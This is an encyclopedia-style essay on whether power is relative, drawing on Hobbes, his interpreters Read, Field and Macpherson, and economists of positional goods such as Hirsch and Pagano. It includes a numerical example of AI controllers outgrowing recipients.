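# Power as a Relative Good: Whether Prosperity Can Make People Secure Against Those Who Gain Faster

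## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim that power is relative is a thesis in political theory. It holds that a person's power, and the security it brings, depend on how their means compare with those of anyone who might oppose them. Growing richer would then not by itself make someone more powerful or secure, since their rivals may grow richer faster. The idea is ancient, and the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave it a famous form when he called power the excess of one person's power over another's. It has lately returned in arguments about artificial intelligence, where *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people keep their wealth but lose economic influence to AI systems.

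Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of land between their houses. One of them comes into money and hires a better lawyer. This improves her chances, unless the other neighbour has come into more money and hired an even better lawyer. In that case she is more likely to lose than before, even though she is richer. If she had spent the money on a new roof, it would have kept the rain out whatever her neighbour did. The claim is plausible for the lawsuit but false for the roof, and much of the argument is about which parts of life are like the lawsuit and which are like the roof.

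### Three versions of the claim

People who call power relative may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of support.

The boldest version of the claim makes it true by definition. It defines power as superiority over others, so two people who grow stronger at the same rate gain no power, just as two people cannot each become taller than the other. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, quotes Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations who comes close to this view. Gilpin holds that "power is always relative" and that one state's gain is necessarily another's loss. He allows that two states may both gain wealth, but argues that what counts politically is how the gains change their relative positions.

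The claim that power is relative can be made true by defining "power" as only superiority over others. In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) borrows the political theorist Felix Oppenheim's test that concepts should not make true by definition what ought to be open to investigation. This definition seems to fail that test. People would still need another word for the ability to feed themselves or cross a river, and whether having more of that ability makes them safer would remain an open question.

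A more careful version of the claim is about conflict rather than the meaning of the word "power". When two parties want incompatible things and each can resist the other, their means offset each other, and the result depends on how those means compare. The lawsuit works this way, as do wars, elections and most arguments over a limited budget. On this version, power is relative in practice whenever people are opposed, but it may not be relative otherwise.

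However, few relationships consist only of opposition. A buyer and a seller both want the sale but disagree about the price. Read thinks it is a mistake to apply the word "power" only to the disagreement in such relationships and treat the cooperation as background. He also points out that generalizing from wars to all power requires a strong assumption, that a party's power in peaceful times depends on its chance of winning some future violent conflict. He thinks we shouldn't be quick to dismiss or accept this assumption, and he leaves open whether it applies as strongly within a country as between countries.

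In the most modest version of the claim, which is about security, someone else's gain makes a person less safe only if the other party can reach that person, has some reason to harm them, and faces no defence or law strong enough to prevent the harm.

Baldwin's account of security allows for this. He accepts that one state's efforts to protect itself sometimes make others less secure, which scholars call the security dilemma. He thinks a concept of security would be seriously defective if it could not describe such cases, and equally defective if it made every security relation fit that pattern. He is also wary of describing states as competitors for security, since the "winner" could be a state surrounded by insecure neighbours, and such a state is not obviously safe. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, reaches a compatible result with a simple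 model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Earlier scholars disagreed over whether states care about their own gains or about their gains compared with others', and mostly traced the disagreement to different assumptions about states' preferences. Powell instead ties the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, so that it changes when the constraints do.

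The conditional version is the hardest to refute because it asserts the least. It also requires the most further argument, since anyone who relies on it has to show that its conditions hold in the case at hand.

### Power, capacity and influence

"Power" has two common senses, and people on opposite sides of this dispute often have different ones in mind. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not it affects anyone else. For example, a person who can swim has the power to cross a pond. Power-over is the ability to affect what another person does or how they fare. A manager who decides which employees work on Christmas Day has power over them. Power-over need not leave the other person worse off, since a good teacher has it over a pupil.

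According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), theorists have long disagreed about whether power means power-over or power-to. The German sociologist Max Weber took the power-over view, defining power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supported the power-to view by pointing to the word's relation to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Some later writers treat power-over, the ability to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power-to, while others think the two are separate ideas that share a word.

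Power over someone can destroy that person's power to do things, which is enough to matter for safety. For example, a tenant may be an excellent cook with a well-stocked kitchen, but a landlord who can evict her at a week's notice has power over whether she goes on cooking there. Read argues that whether one person's gain is another's loss becomes a serious theoretical question only for those who care about both kinds of power, and so about how one person's power-over affects another's power-to.

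Capacity means the resources and skills a party could use in a contest, such as money, weapons, computing power, information and allies. In the lawsuit, it includes each neighbour's savings and any relative with legal training. Relative power is one party's capacity compared with that of the parties who might oppose it. Distinguishing capacity from power helps to answer an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that power is a relation between people, not something they can possess in larger or smaller amounts. People can possess and count savings and weapons, but what these allow them to do to someone else depends on who that person is and on the situation, since a tank that would help in a battle doesn't help in a lawsuit.

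Influence is power-over that works without the threat of a severe penalty. A friend whose opinion of a film decides whether others go to see it has influence. Read reports that some writers in the American debates of the 1960s refused to count influence as power and kept that word for cases backed by severe sanctions. The label matters little, because a group that nobody threatens may still find that its views no longer affect what happens to it, and people have reason to care about that loss.

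Read observes that being treated well does not show that a person has much power if the benefits come entirely through someone else's act. Read's example is a slaveholder who feeds his slaves well. The slaves eat better, but they have no more say than before over whether they will eat tomorrow.

### Zero-sum and variable-sum

A situation is zero-sum if one party's gain is always matched by an equal loss to others. Poker among friends is the usual example, because whatever one player takes home, the others have lost. A situation is variable-sum if all parties can gain or lose together. Two neighbours who lend each other tools both gain. If they go to court over a strip of land and the legal fees exceed its value, both can lose.

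The idea that power is zero-sum is much older than game theory, which supplied the term. Read cites Benedict Anderson, a historian of Southeast Asia, who found that the ancient Javanese assumed the amount of power in the universe was constant, so that concentrating it in one place reduced it elsewhere.

"Relative" and "zero-sum" are easily confused. In a footrace, every runner can improve on last year's time, so times are variable-sum. Places are zero-sum, because a runner who moves up pushes someone else down. Capacity can behave like times, while relative power behaves like places. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about who has gained what and still disagree about whether everyone has gained power, if one means capacity and the other means relative power.

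### Security against nature and against other people

Baldwin defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, meaning whatever a person or state already has and wants to keep. He adapted this from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who wrote in 1952 of an absence of threats. Baldwin's wording covers harm from earthquakes as well as from armies. The dispute over relative power concerns a narrower kind of security, a low probability that others will take away one's life, liberty or means. A shopkeeper has this kind of security if she can lock up at night and expect to find her stock there in the morning.

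Security in this sense comes in degrees. Nobody can attain absolute security, so Baldwin sides with the critics of Jacob Devers, an American general who insisted that a nation is either secure or insecure. The useful question is therefore whether harm becomes more or less likely as others gain. Baldwin also asks what period the security is meant to cover, because a high fence, a fierce dog and a gun may protect a household from its neighbours this year, but making friends with them may protect it better over twenty years.

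His earthquake example shows an important difference between natural hazards and attackers. A state cannot prevent an earthquake, so it adopts building codes, which reduce the damage but not the chance of an earthquake. It can make a military attack less likely through deterrence, which influences the attacker's decision. But unlike an earthquake, an attacker can also respond to good defences by inspecting them, saving up, and returning with a stronger force.

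Wealth protects people against hunger, disease, cold and flood, however much other people have. In *When Does Equality Matter?*, the philosopher Scanlon compares life expectancy for men in Malawi with the much higher figures for China and the United States, and calls the Malawian figure appalling. He argues that the problem is how low that figure is, and that the gap between the countries matters as evidence that these early deaths are avoidable. A fall in American life expectancy would narrow the gap, but it would be no consolation to anyone.

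The dispute is about security against other people, rather than against natural dangers such as crop failure. The two kinds of danger can overlap, since hunger can come from a failed crop or from a siege. A bigger harvest helps a family whose crop failed last year, but it does not protect their grain from an armed band, and it may attract one.

Scanlon argues that some objections to the gap between rich and poor have a firmer basis than envy, though critics of equality have often attributed them to resentment of the rich. If a few people control almost all the wealth in a society, they may gain an unacceptable degree of control over where others work, what they can buy and what their lives are like. Scanlon distinguishes people's reason to want good options of their own from their reason not to want to be under someone else's control, even if that person never interferes.

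One way to tell envy from fear is to imagine the richer party on a distant island, where it could never affect anyone else. Others might still envy it, but they would have no reason to worry about their safety or influence.

### Two groups that grow at different speeds

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Controllers direct advanced AI and the wealth it produces, while recipients get a share of that wealth without directing it. Recipients start with 20 units of capacity and controllers with 80. Recipients' capacity then grows tenfold and controllers' grows a hundredfold.

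| | At the start | After growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' capacity | 20 | 200 | 10 times as much |
| Controllers' capacity | 80 | 8,000 | 100 times as much |
| Total capacity | 100 | 8,200 | 82 times as much |
| Recipients' share of the total | 20% | about 2.4% | down by about 17.6 points |
| Controllers' units for each recipient unit | 4 | 40 | 10 times as many |

Recipients are ten times better off, and nobody has taken anything from them. Capacity is variable-sum here, since both groups gained. Yet the recipients' share of total capacity has fallen from a fifth to about a fortieth (200 divided by 8,200). To keep their share at a fifth, they would have needed to grow a hundredfold, as the other group did, to 2,000 units.

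If power is relative by definition, the recipients have lost power. If it is relative only where people are opposed, they have lost power in whatever they and the controllers dispute but gained it nearly everywhere else, because they have ten times the means to treat an illness or rebuild after a flood.

We cannot tell from the table alone whether the recipients are less safe from the controllers. They may have been helpless already at four to one, in which case forty to one makes little difference. Perhaps 200 units will buy a defence that 8,000 units cannot break and that 20 units could not have bought. Courts may stop the controllers from using their advantage, or the controllers may have no wish to use it. It is also possible that the recipients were safe at the start only because attacking them would have taken more resources than the controllers could spare, and that a group with 8,000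 units can spare them.

Hobbes gives reasons to fear a falling share of power. So do economists who treat power as a positional good, one whose value depends on where its owner stands relative to others, and strategists who tie security to relative strength. Their opponents hold that power is an ability everyone can gain, that a society's total power can grow, that strong defence can make a weaker party safe, or that institutions can protect people who have little power of their own.

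## Hobbes on power as excess over others

Hobbes gave two long accounts of power, eleven years apart, and the phrase about excess comes from the earlier one, in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640). He first lists what he counts as power, which includes the faculties of body and mind, such as strength and knowledge, and the things people acquire through them, namely riches, positions of authority, friends and good luck. So far, a person could have power with nobody else around, since a castaway can be strong and know how to fish.

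Hobbes observes that one man's power "resisteth and hindereth" the effects of another's, and concludes that power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". He adds that equal opposed powers destroy each other, and calls their opposition contention.

Power as excess over others works like strength in a tug-of-war. If both teams pull with a force of 10, the rope stays where it is. If one pulls with 10 and the other with 7, the rope moves as though a single team were pulling with 3. The losing team is as strong as before, but its strength only cancels 7 of the winners' 10. Taken literally, an excess is a difference, not a ratio, which has the odd consequence that the stronger side gains power when both sides grow at the same rate. If both teams double their strength, to 20 and 14, the ratio between them stays the same but the excess rises from 3 to 6. Hobbes does no such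 calculation, and he probably had nothing so exact in mind.

Hobbes infers that power is excess over others from the premise that people's powers resist each other. Where nobody resists, there is no opposing power to subtract, so the inference doesn't apply.

A chapter later Hobbes compares human life to a race. He admits that the comparison doesn't hold in every point, but thinks it helps readers remember the passions. He supposes that the race has no goal or prize except "being foremost". To look at those behind is glory, and to look at those ahead is humility. Trying to overtake the next runner is emulation, while trying to overthrow him is envy. Continually passing the runner in front is felicity, continually being passed is misery, and leaving the course is death. Hobbes also includes charity, which is carrying along someone who is holding on.

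The race and the tug-of-war make power relative for different reasons. Runners are rivals only because the prize depends on rank; one runner's speed does not reduce another's. In a tug-of-war, the teams may want anything, but each has to overcome the other's resistance to get it. A person who stopped caring about rank would no longer be in the race, but she would still need enough power to resist anyone who wanted her land.

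In 1640 Hobbes comes close to saying that everyone cares about rank. He writes that people's appetite grows as they gain riches, honours or other power, and that those who reach the top in one kind of power pursue another as long as they think themselves behind anyone in anything. His examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who fought as a gladiator. But he also describes people who mostly want ease and food, and who he thinks take less delight in honour and glory.

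### Means, friends and prey

Hobbes starts again in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), defining a man's power more broadly as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". This covers anything that helps people get what they think they want, even a fishing rod.

Hobbes defines natural power comparatively, as "the eminence of the faculties of body or mind". His examples include extraordinary strength, so ordinary strength seems not to be enough. "Eminent" can also mean conspicuous, and Hobbes appears to use it in that sense when he discusses the sciences. He calls them a small power because they are not eminent, and so other people do not acknowledge them in anyone.

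People gain instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, through their natural powers or through luck, and then use them to gain more. Hobbes likens power to fame, which increases as it spreads, and to heavy bodies, which move faster the further they go. If he is right, the gap between a more powerful party and a less powerful one tends to widen.

Powers can also add up when people are on the same side. Hobbes thinks the greatest human power is the combined power of most people, united by consent in one person, and he counts friends and servants as power because they are "strengths united".

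In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Hobbes counts riches as power when their owner is generous, since generosity wins friends and servants. Without generosity, riches provide no defence and "expose men to envy, as a prey". Prosperity may therefore leave a miser without friends in more danger than when he was poor.

On this account, a rich man who gives money away gains followers, so his power may grow along with the comfort of the people he helps. In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes adds that people who receive more than they can repay from someone they consider an equal come to hate him secretly, because obligation is a kind of bondage. But he thinks they are inclined to love a giver they already acknowledge as their superior, because the debt lowers them no further.

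### Why moderate people want more

In his best-known sentence on the subject, from the same chapter, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He explains that this desire can come from insecurity, because people cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they have now "without the acquisition of more". His example is kings, who have the most power and still turn to securing it, at home by laws and abroad by wars. He also leaves room for some greed. He says only that the cause is "not always" a hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power, and once his kings are secure they go on to want something else, perhaps fame from new conquests, ease, or admiration for some skill.

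In chapter 13, Hobbes explains why keeping what one has requires gaining more by imagining people living without a government. He begins from their rough equality. One person may be plainly stronger than another, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind, since prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains alike with time. He also argues, partly as a joke, that there is no better sign that wisdom is equally distributed than that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share.

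Hobbes argues that equality makes people insecure. People with about the same abilities have about the same hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps his life or liberty as well. The invaders then face the same danger from someone else.

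In Hobbes's argument, the weak man needs only enough strength to kill someone who is asleep, and that amount does not rise as the strong man gets stronger. Hobbes therefore relies at a central point on an ability that is not relative. That ability would no longer be enough if the strong could protect themselves against every plot and alliance. They would then have no reason to fear the weak, and the equality from which Hobbes starts would be gone.

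Hobbes names three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, sometimes over no more than "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan. The Second Part* that no fixed number of people is enough to guarantee safety. They can judge whether they are enough only "by comparison with the enemy we fear". When groups are small, a few extra people on one side can decide the outcome, which encourages attack. Three newcomers can turn a fight of five against five into eight against five, but they would hardly matter in a fight of five thousand against five thousand.

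According to Hobbes, defenders are numerous enough when their enemy's advantage is not so plain and decisive that it moves him to attack. They can therefore be safe without equaling the enemy, as long as they are not too much weaker.

Numbers are also useless if each member of a multitude follows their own judgment. Hobbes warns that such people reduce their strength "by mutual opposition to nothing", and that a very few people who agree can easily subdue them. He had described opposing powers cancelling each other in 1640, but here the cancelling happens within one side. His remedy is a sovereign strong enough to protect people from one another and from outsiders.

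### The argument in steps

Together these chapters contain an argument that leads from modest wants to endless accumulation. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A person wants to live moderately well, and to be sure of going on doing so.
2. This takes means, such as land, food and tools, and other people are able to take them away. Rough equality matters here, because it puts everybody within somebody's reach.
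3. Some of those people may want to take them. Scarcity is enough for this, since two people cannot both eat the same loaf.
4. She cannot tell who will attack or rely on anyone's promise not to, and no authority will step in. This step needs distrust. If she could trust her neighbours, she could stop here with what she has.
5. Whether she could beat off an attack depends on her strength compared with that of the attackers.
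6. Their strength may grow while hers stands still, so she has to gain more, and if possible master others before they master her. This is where Hobbes brings in glory. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and those who would be content "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long if they only defend themselves.
7. Her neighbours reason in the same way about her, so her gains give them cause to seek more, and theirs give her cause in turn.

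The argument may not need anyone who really seeks glory. Hobbes recommends "anticipation", which means mastering others before they can attack, and he does so before he mentions people who enjoy conquest. Suppose everyone in a valley wants only a quiet life, but nobody knows this about the others. Each household may arm itself in case a neighbour is a conqueror, and the neighbours will see the weapons and arm themselves too. Still, this fear would be hard to sustain if nobody had ever heard of an attack by someone who already had enough. Scarcity could cause the fear instead, since a hungry neighbour is dangerous even if he doesn't seek glory.

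Glory matters more to where the accumulation of power ends. Hobbes tells a frightened person to gain power only until she sees "no other power great enough to endanger" her. Since people are roughly equal, she will probably never reach that point, so in practice her desire for power is perpetual. If she did reach it, she would no longer have reason to continue out of fear, though someone who loved conquest for its own sake would still have reason to go on.

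Two of the steps are open to doubt even if nobody trusts anyone. Hobbes assumes that people who stay on the defensive will lose in the end, but whether they do depends on how hard they are to attack. He also writes in *Of the Difference of Manners* that fear of oppression leads a man either to anticipate, meaning to strike first, or to seek help from others, and someone with reliable allies does not need to accumulate so much power.

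As evidence of distrust, Hobbes points to the reader's own habits. Even in a country with laws and armed officers, the reader arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests inside his own house. These habits show that people expect some theft. They give much less support to the idea that people would be wise to conquer their neighbours, which most people who lock their doors don't try to do.

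Kings are a better example, since no common power rules over them. Hobbes compares them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, the weapons being forts, guns and spies. But he adds that this does not lead to the misery of life without government, because by keeping up this posture kings also keep up the industry of their subjects. So by his account ordinary people can prosper for a long time while their rulers distrust each other.

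### Why Hobbes kept the language of excess

If power is a means to some good, everyone might gain it together, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an excess over others. In *Thomas Hobbes*, Read (1991) asks why Hobbes needed both descriptions. Part of the answer is that people without trust have to act as if every gain were someone else's loss, even though this leaves almost everyone worse off. But that doesn't explain why Hobbes still uses both descriptions once a government has made trust possible. He writes that the power and honour of subjects "vanisheth in the presence of the Power Sovereign", but also that a monarch's riches, power and honour come only from the riches, strength and reputation of those same subjects.

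Read considers the three causes of quarrel separately. Glory is zero-sum by definition, because it means thinking one's own power greater than a rival's. But people can often gain wealth together, and Hobbes complains that without government there is no industry, farming or navigation. There is even less reason for one person's safety to reduce another's, because peace makes both safer. Read concludes that nothing in Hobbes's account of basic human aims requires a zero-sum view of power.

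In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes explains why people cannot live together as bees and ants do. One of his reasons is that man, whose joy lies in comparing himself with others, "can relish nothing but what is eminent". If he meant this literally, nobody would enjoy a gain that everyone else shared. But chapter 13 describes people who would be glad to live within modest bounds, so he is probably exaggerating.

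To explain why the zero-sum language survives under a government, Read turns to Hobbes's physics, in which power is the same as cause. If A causes what B does, B cannot also cause what A does. And if B causes what C does, then A causes that too. People without a government do not fit this pattern, because A might command B, B might rob C, and C might kill A.

A government creates power over people by setting up a chain of command. Hobbes defines a command as an instruction that gives no reason except the will of the person who issues it. In an army, orders go from the general to the colonel to the sergeant and never back up. Read calls this kind of power artificial because it rests on a fiction that everyone involved keeps up. The sergeant obeys because he accepts a duty, but both sides treat the order as if it had moved him like a billiard ball. Within such a chain, one person commands and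 the other obeys, so power is zero-sum however well the two get on.

Subjects keep their muscles, brains and money under a sovereign. Read compares the arrangement to a bank, where the same money counts as both a deposit and a loan, except that these depositors can never make a withdrawal. On this interpretation, Hobbes treats artificial power as zero-sum, but not natural power. Read doubts that subjects who do well under a sovereign have become more powerful, since they have given up the right to govern themselves. The same doubt applies to the well-fed slaves in Read's later article.

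### Whether comparison is part of the concept

Even the sentence about excess may not be a definition of power. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, calls it the "positionality claim" and illustrates it with two people racing for an apple. Relative speed determines who gets the apple, so the slower runner's speed achieves nothing. But the slower runner can still run, and Field argues that in 1640 Hobbes normally uses "power" to mean this plain ability.

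Field's evidence comes from how Hobbes uses the word. He often identifies power with the faculties themselves. He defines glory and honour by an excess of power, which would be odd if power already meant an excess. He also speaks of people with equal powers, who would have no power at all under the comparative definition. The famous passage has the same problem, since equal powers could not destroy one another if they did not exist.

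The wording of the sentence counts against Field, since it says what power "simply is". She accepts that the sentence proposes a new use of the word, but argues that Hobbes hardly ever adopts it. This seems right, so Hobbes better supports the more limited view that people's powers offset each other when they are opposed than the view that power is relative by definition.

Field also argues that Hobbes had changed his mind by 1651. In the earlier book, riches were honourable as signs of the abilities that had acquired them. In *Leviathan*, they are a power in their own right, provided they win people over. A reputation for some quality is also a power, even if it is false. Field applies this to the sovereign, who has no unusual personal strength. Soldiers, guards and judges carry out his orders because each expects the others to do the same. Power of this kind can grow or vanish quickly,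 because people like to back whoever others are backing.

On this account, speed decides the race for the apple only if everyone keeps to the rules. The slower runner may have friends who will block the faster one, or enough money to buy the apple. Field takes this to show that a person's power in *Leviathan* lies mainly in relations with other people, above all in their allegiance.

Comparison still matters when power depends on allegiance. If both runners bring friends, the one with more friends will probably get the apple, and Hobbes still tells people in chapter 17 to measure their numbers against the enemy they fear. But on Field's reading, someone who wants to be safe should worry more about whose side other people would take than about whether a rival has become richer.

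The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson put more weight on rivalry. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), he read Hobbes as describing a market society, in which everyone's power opposes everyone else's. He emphasized a passage in *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* where Hobbes calls a man's worth his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. The buyer sets this price, so an able general is worth much more in wartime than in peacetime, while an honest judge is worth much more in peacetime.

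The philosopher Isaiah Berlin reviewed Macpherson's book in *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson* (online edition, 2022). He says Macpherson's Hobbes describes a perpetual war between property owners, who count their own persons as part of their property. On Macpherson's account, this view replaced an older picture of people as social creatures with common aims. If Macpherson is right, Hobbes may have described how power works in one kind of society, and his conclusions need not hold in others.

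Field replies that Macpherson reads the rivalry of the earlier book into the social relations in *Leviathan*. Macpherson had complained that Hobbes paid too much attention to the forces that drive people apart and did not foresee that cohesive classes would form. Field grants the point about classes but finds the tenth chapter full of forces that draw people together, such as the hope of help from a rich patron. The passage about price also fits her reading, since people may value a general highly because he can defend them all against a common enemy.

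## The economic case that power is a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch wanted to explain why rich societies stay so attached to economic growth when its results keep disappointing them. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he argues that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He coined the term "positional goods" for such things. If power is one of them, a society cannot make its members more powerful by making them all richer.

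### What growth cannot supply

Hirsch divides the economy into a material and a positional part. The material economy produces things like washing machines, which workers can make in growing numbers as technology improves, without any loss of quality. The positional economy covers things that stay scarce whatever the technology, and things that get worse as more people use them.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, finds three kinds of special scarcity in Hirsch's book. Some things are physically scarce because no more can be made, such as Rembrandt's paintings. Others are scarce because people want them for being rare, like a badge that would be worthless if everybody wore one. The third kind covers things that people want for their own sake but that other users spoil, such as a quiet beach. Hirsch puts leadership in this third group because he thinks people enjoy leading alone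 more than sharing the lead.

When too many people want a positional good, Hirsch expects one of three results. If anyone can use the good, it becomes crowded. For example, families move to a suburb to be near the countryside, and then a newer suburb cuts them off from it. If the good has owners, it goes to the highest bidders. If people compete for senior jobs, they spend longer in education to get posts that once required less. In all three cases people may spend more and end up no better off. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," Hirsch writes, in a line Drissen quotes in *A Losing Game*.

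Suppose the recipients and controllers in the earlier example both spend the same fraction of their wealth in the auction for a thousand seaside plots. The recipients start with a fifth of the total wealth, so they can buy 200 plots. After the recipients grow ten times richer and the controllers a hundred times richer, the recipients can buy only about 24, because the controllers have driven up the price.

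Losing land by the sea is a real loss for the recipients, but it does not give the controllers any say over how the recipients spend their days. Hirsch's account of scarcity explains why the poorer recipients lose the auction, but it does not by itself show that anyone has power over them.

### Pagano's plus and minus signs

In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano argues that Hirsch used the term "positional good" for two different kinds of good. A person can enjoy a beach alone, and more easily than with others there, and people with similar wealth and tastes could share the beaches equally. Pagano thinks power can't be enjoyed alone or shared equally, since nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated. He therefore reserves the term for goods that one person can have only if another has a negative amount.

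In his definition, when person *h* consumes an amount *x* of a good, person *i* consumes *t* times *x*. If *h* eats a loaf, *i* gets none of it, so *t* is 0 and the loaf is a private good. If *h* enjoys the light of a street lamp, *i* enjoys the same light, so *t* is +1 and the lamp is a pure public good. For a pure positional good, *t* is −1, so *i* consumes −*x*. Goods with values of *t* in between are partly public or partly positional.

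Pagano illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe. While Robinson is alone on his island, he cannot tell private goods from public ones or consume positional goods at all. The differences between the three kinds of goods appear when Friday arrives.

| Kind of good | Robinson | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | + | + |
| Private good, consumed by Robinson | + | 0 |
| Private good, consumed by Friday | 0 | + |
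| Positional good, Robinson on top | + | − |
| Positional good, Friday on top | − | + |
| Public bad | − | − |

With more than two people, positional goods differ in how many of the others get the negative amount. Pagano calls a good "bi-positional" if only one other person gets the negative amount. His example is the relation of master and servant, which leaves everyone else at zero. A good is "pan-positional" if everyone else gets the negative amount, as with a lead in a football league.

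Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, restates the definition as a rule that everyone's consumption of a positional good adds up to zero. This is right for a master and one servant, but not for a pan-positional good among more than two people. In a league of twenty teams, a three-point lead for one team would mean minus three for each of the other nineteen, for a total of minus 54. So by Pagano's definition, consumption of some positional goods adds up to less than zero.

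### Why people would buy too much power

Economists have a rule for how much of a good a society should produce. For a private good, production should stop when the last unit is worth to its buyer just what it costs. A public good benefits many people at once, so the rule adds up what the last unit is worth to all of them. Pagano extends the rule to positional goods by subtracting what the unit is worth to those who get the negative amount. In symbols, the general condition is

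MRSᵢ + Σ tₕᵢ MRSₕ = MRT

where MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is how much of an ordinary good a person would give up for one more unit. MRT, the marginal rate of transformation, is how much of the ordinary good society has to give up to produce that unit. The sum runs over everyone except the buyer, *i*. If *t* is 0 for all of them, the sum disappears and the private rule is left. If *t* is −1 for all of them, the condition becomes

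MRSᵢ − Σ MRSₕ = MRT

Suppose a lord would give ten sacks of grain for a little more power over his servant, and the guards he needs for it cost five. He will hire them. But the servant would give seven sacks to prevent this, so the extra power is worth only three sacks to the two of them together, less than the five it costs. Vatiero describes the proper charge as a "double price", the cost of production plus the harm to the other party. Here that would be twelve sacks, which is more than the lord would pay.

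In practice nobody charges him the other seven. Pagano compares this with the problem of public goods. People put up too few street lamps, for example, because the neighbours who benefit don't pay the person who puts one up. With positional goods people supply too much, because the buyer doesn't compensate those who lose.

The rule is about efficiency and is a poor guide to whether the lord ought to have this power. If he were rich enough to give twenty sacks for it, the purchase would satisfy the rule, although the servant would be no better off. Her seven sacks may also depend more on how little she has than on how much she minds.

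Competing for position can leave both sides worse off. In *Positional goods and legal orderings*, Pagano and Vatiero (2018) imagine Robinson and Friday each choosing between a safe job with low pay and a dangerous one with high pay. To use invented numbers, suppose the safe job is worth 10 to each of them and the dangerous one 8, after allowing for injuries. Both would choose the safe job. Now suppose that whoever earns more also gains 4 from being ahead, while the other loses 4 from being behind. If Friday takes the safe job, Robinson gets 12 from the dangerous job instead of 10 from the safe one. If Friday takes the dangerous job, Robinson gets 8 by doing the same and only 6 by staying safe. Friday faces the same choice, so both take the dangerous job. Neither is ahead, and each gets 8 instead of 10. In the paper's example the higher earner buys a bigger car, but the result would be the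 same if he bought a weapon.

Pagano thinks competition of this kind shapes whole societies. In agrarian societies, birth mostly determined who had power, and power determined who could get wealth and schooling, so most people had little reason to invest in either. In industrial societies, people can gain power through wealth and education, but each person's lead lasts only until somebody else accumulates more. Pagano concludes that people tend to accumulate too much. This resembles Hobbes's "power after power", but is driven by rivalry rather than fear. Pagano admits that the contrast between the two societies may be too schematic. Much of what people acquire in this competition also has other uses, since a chemistry degree that no longer wins its holder a senior job may still have taught her useful chemistry.

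National security is his most interesting example because it is both a public good and a positional good. Suppose a country of a million people can build a fleet for £8 million. Each citizen would be willing to pay £10 for the protection, and none can have it without the others, so *t* is +1 among them. If payment were voluntary, many would wait for others to pay, and the fleet might never be built. A government can solve this with taxes, since the fleet is worth £10 million to its citizens and costs only £8 million.

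But the country also has a rival of the same size, where each person would pay £6 to stop the fleet. For them *t* is −1. After subtracting their £6 million, the fleet is worth £4 million to the two countries together, half of what it costs. The tax that solves the problem at home therefore pays for too much naval power, and if the rival builds its own fleet in response, the result is an arms race. Pagano says only that one nation's security *can* make another insecure. An air-raid siren, for example, protects people at home without threatening anybody abroad, so its *t* for the rival would be 0.

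### Comparison, place and supply

Other writers call a good "positional" without requiring that anyone have a negative amount of it. The American economist Robert Frank, whose definition Tyssedal calls the most used in economics, applies the term to goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. A suit may look shabby only because everyone else at the interview has a better one. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones may sound worse once their owner has tried a newer pair, which is disappointing but gives nobody power over the owner.

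In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave a definition that fits power better. They call a good positional if its absolute value to its possessors "depends on those possessors' place in the distribution of the good". Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. The neighbours' lawsuit over a strip of land fits this definition well, and any kind of capacity is a positional good in this sense whenever two parties use it against each other.

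Brighouse and Swift conclude that growth cannot help those who have less of a positional good, because they can get more only if others get less. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, disagrees about most of their examples. If an economy creates more jobs, people with less education may find better work even though their educational rank stays the same. Freiman distinguishes goods that are positional in principle from those that are positional only in practice, meaning goods for which growth could help, but too little or too late. Wealth as a means to safety could be positional only in practice, or not positional at all, if growth lets weaker people buy protection that stronger people cannot overcome.

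Tyssedal interprets Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. He thinks this idea explains Brighouse and Swift's concept of positional goods. Suppose ten people compete for three attractive jobs, and employers choose the three with the most education. Education is worth more to those near the top only because there are just three jobs. Taking some education away from the best educated would not create a fourth job.

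In the lawsuit, too, the neighbours' relative savings matter because there is only one strip of land. If each could have an equally good strip, a richer neighbour would not threaten the other's garden. So anyone who claims that a rival's growing wealth makes people weaker should be able to name the thing in dispute and explain why growth won't produce more of it, which is easier to do for a political office than for food.

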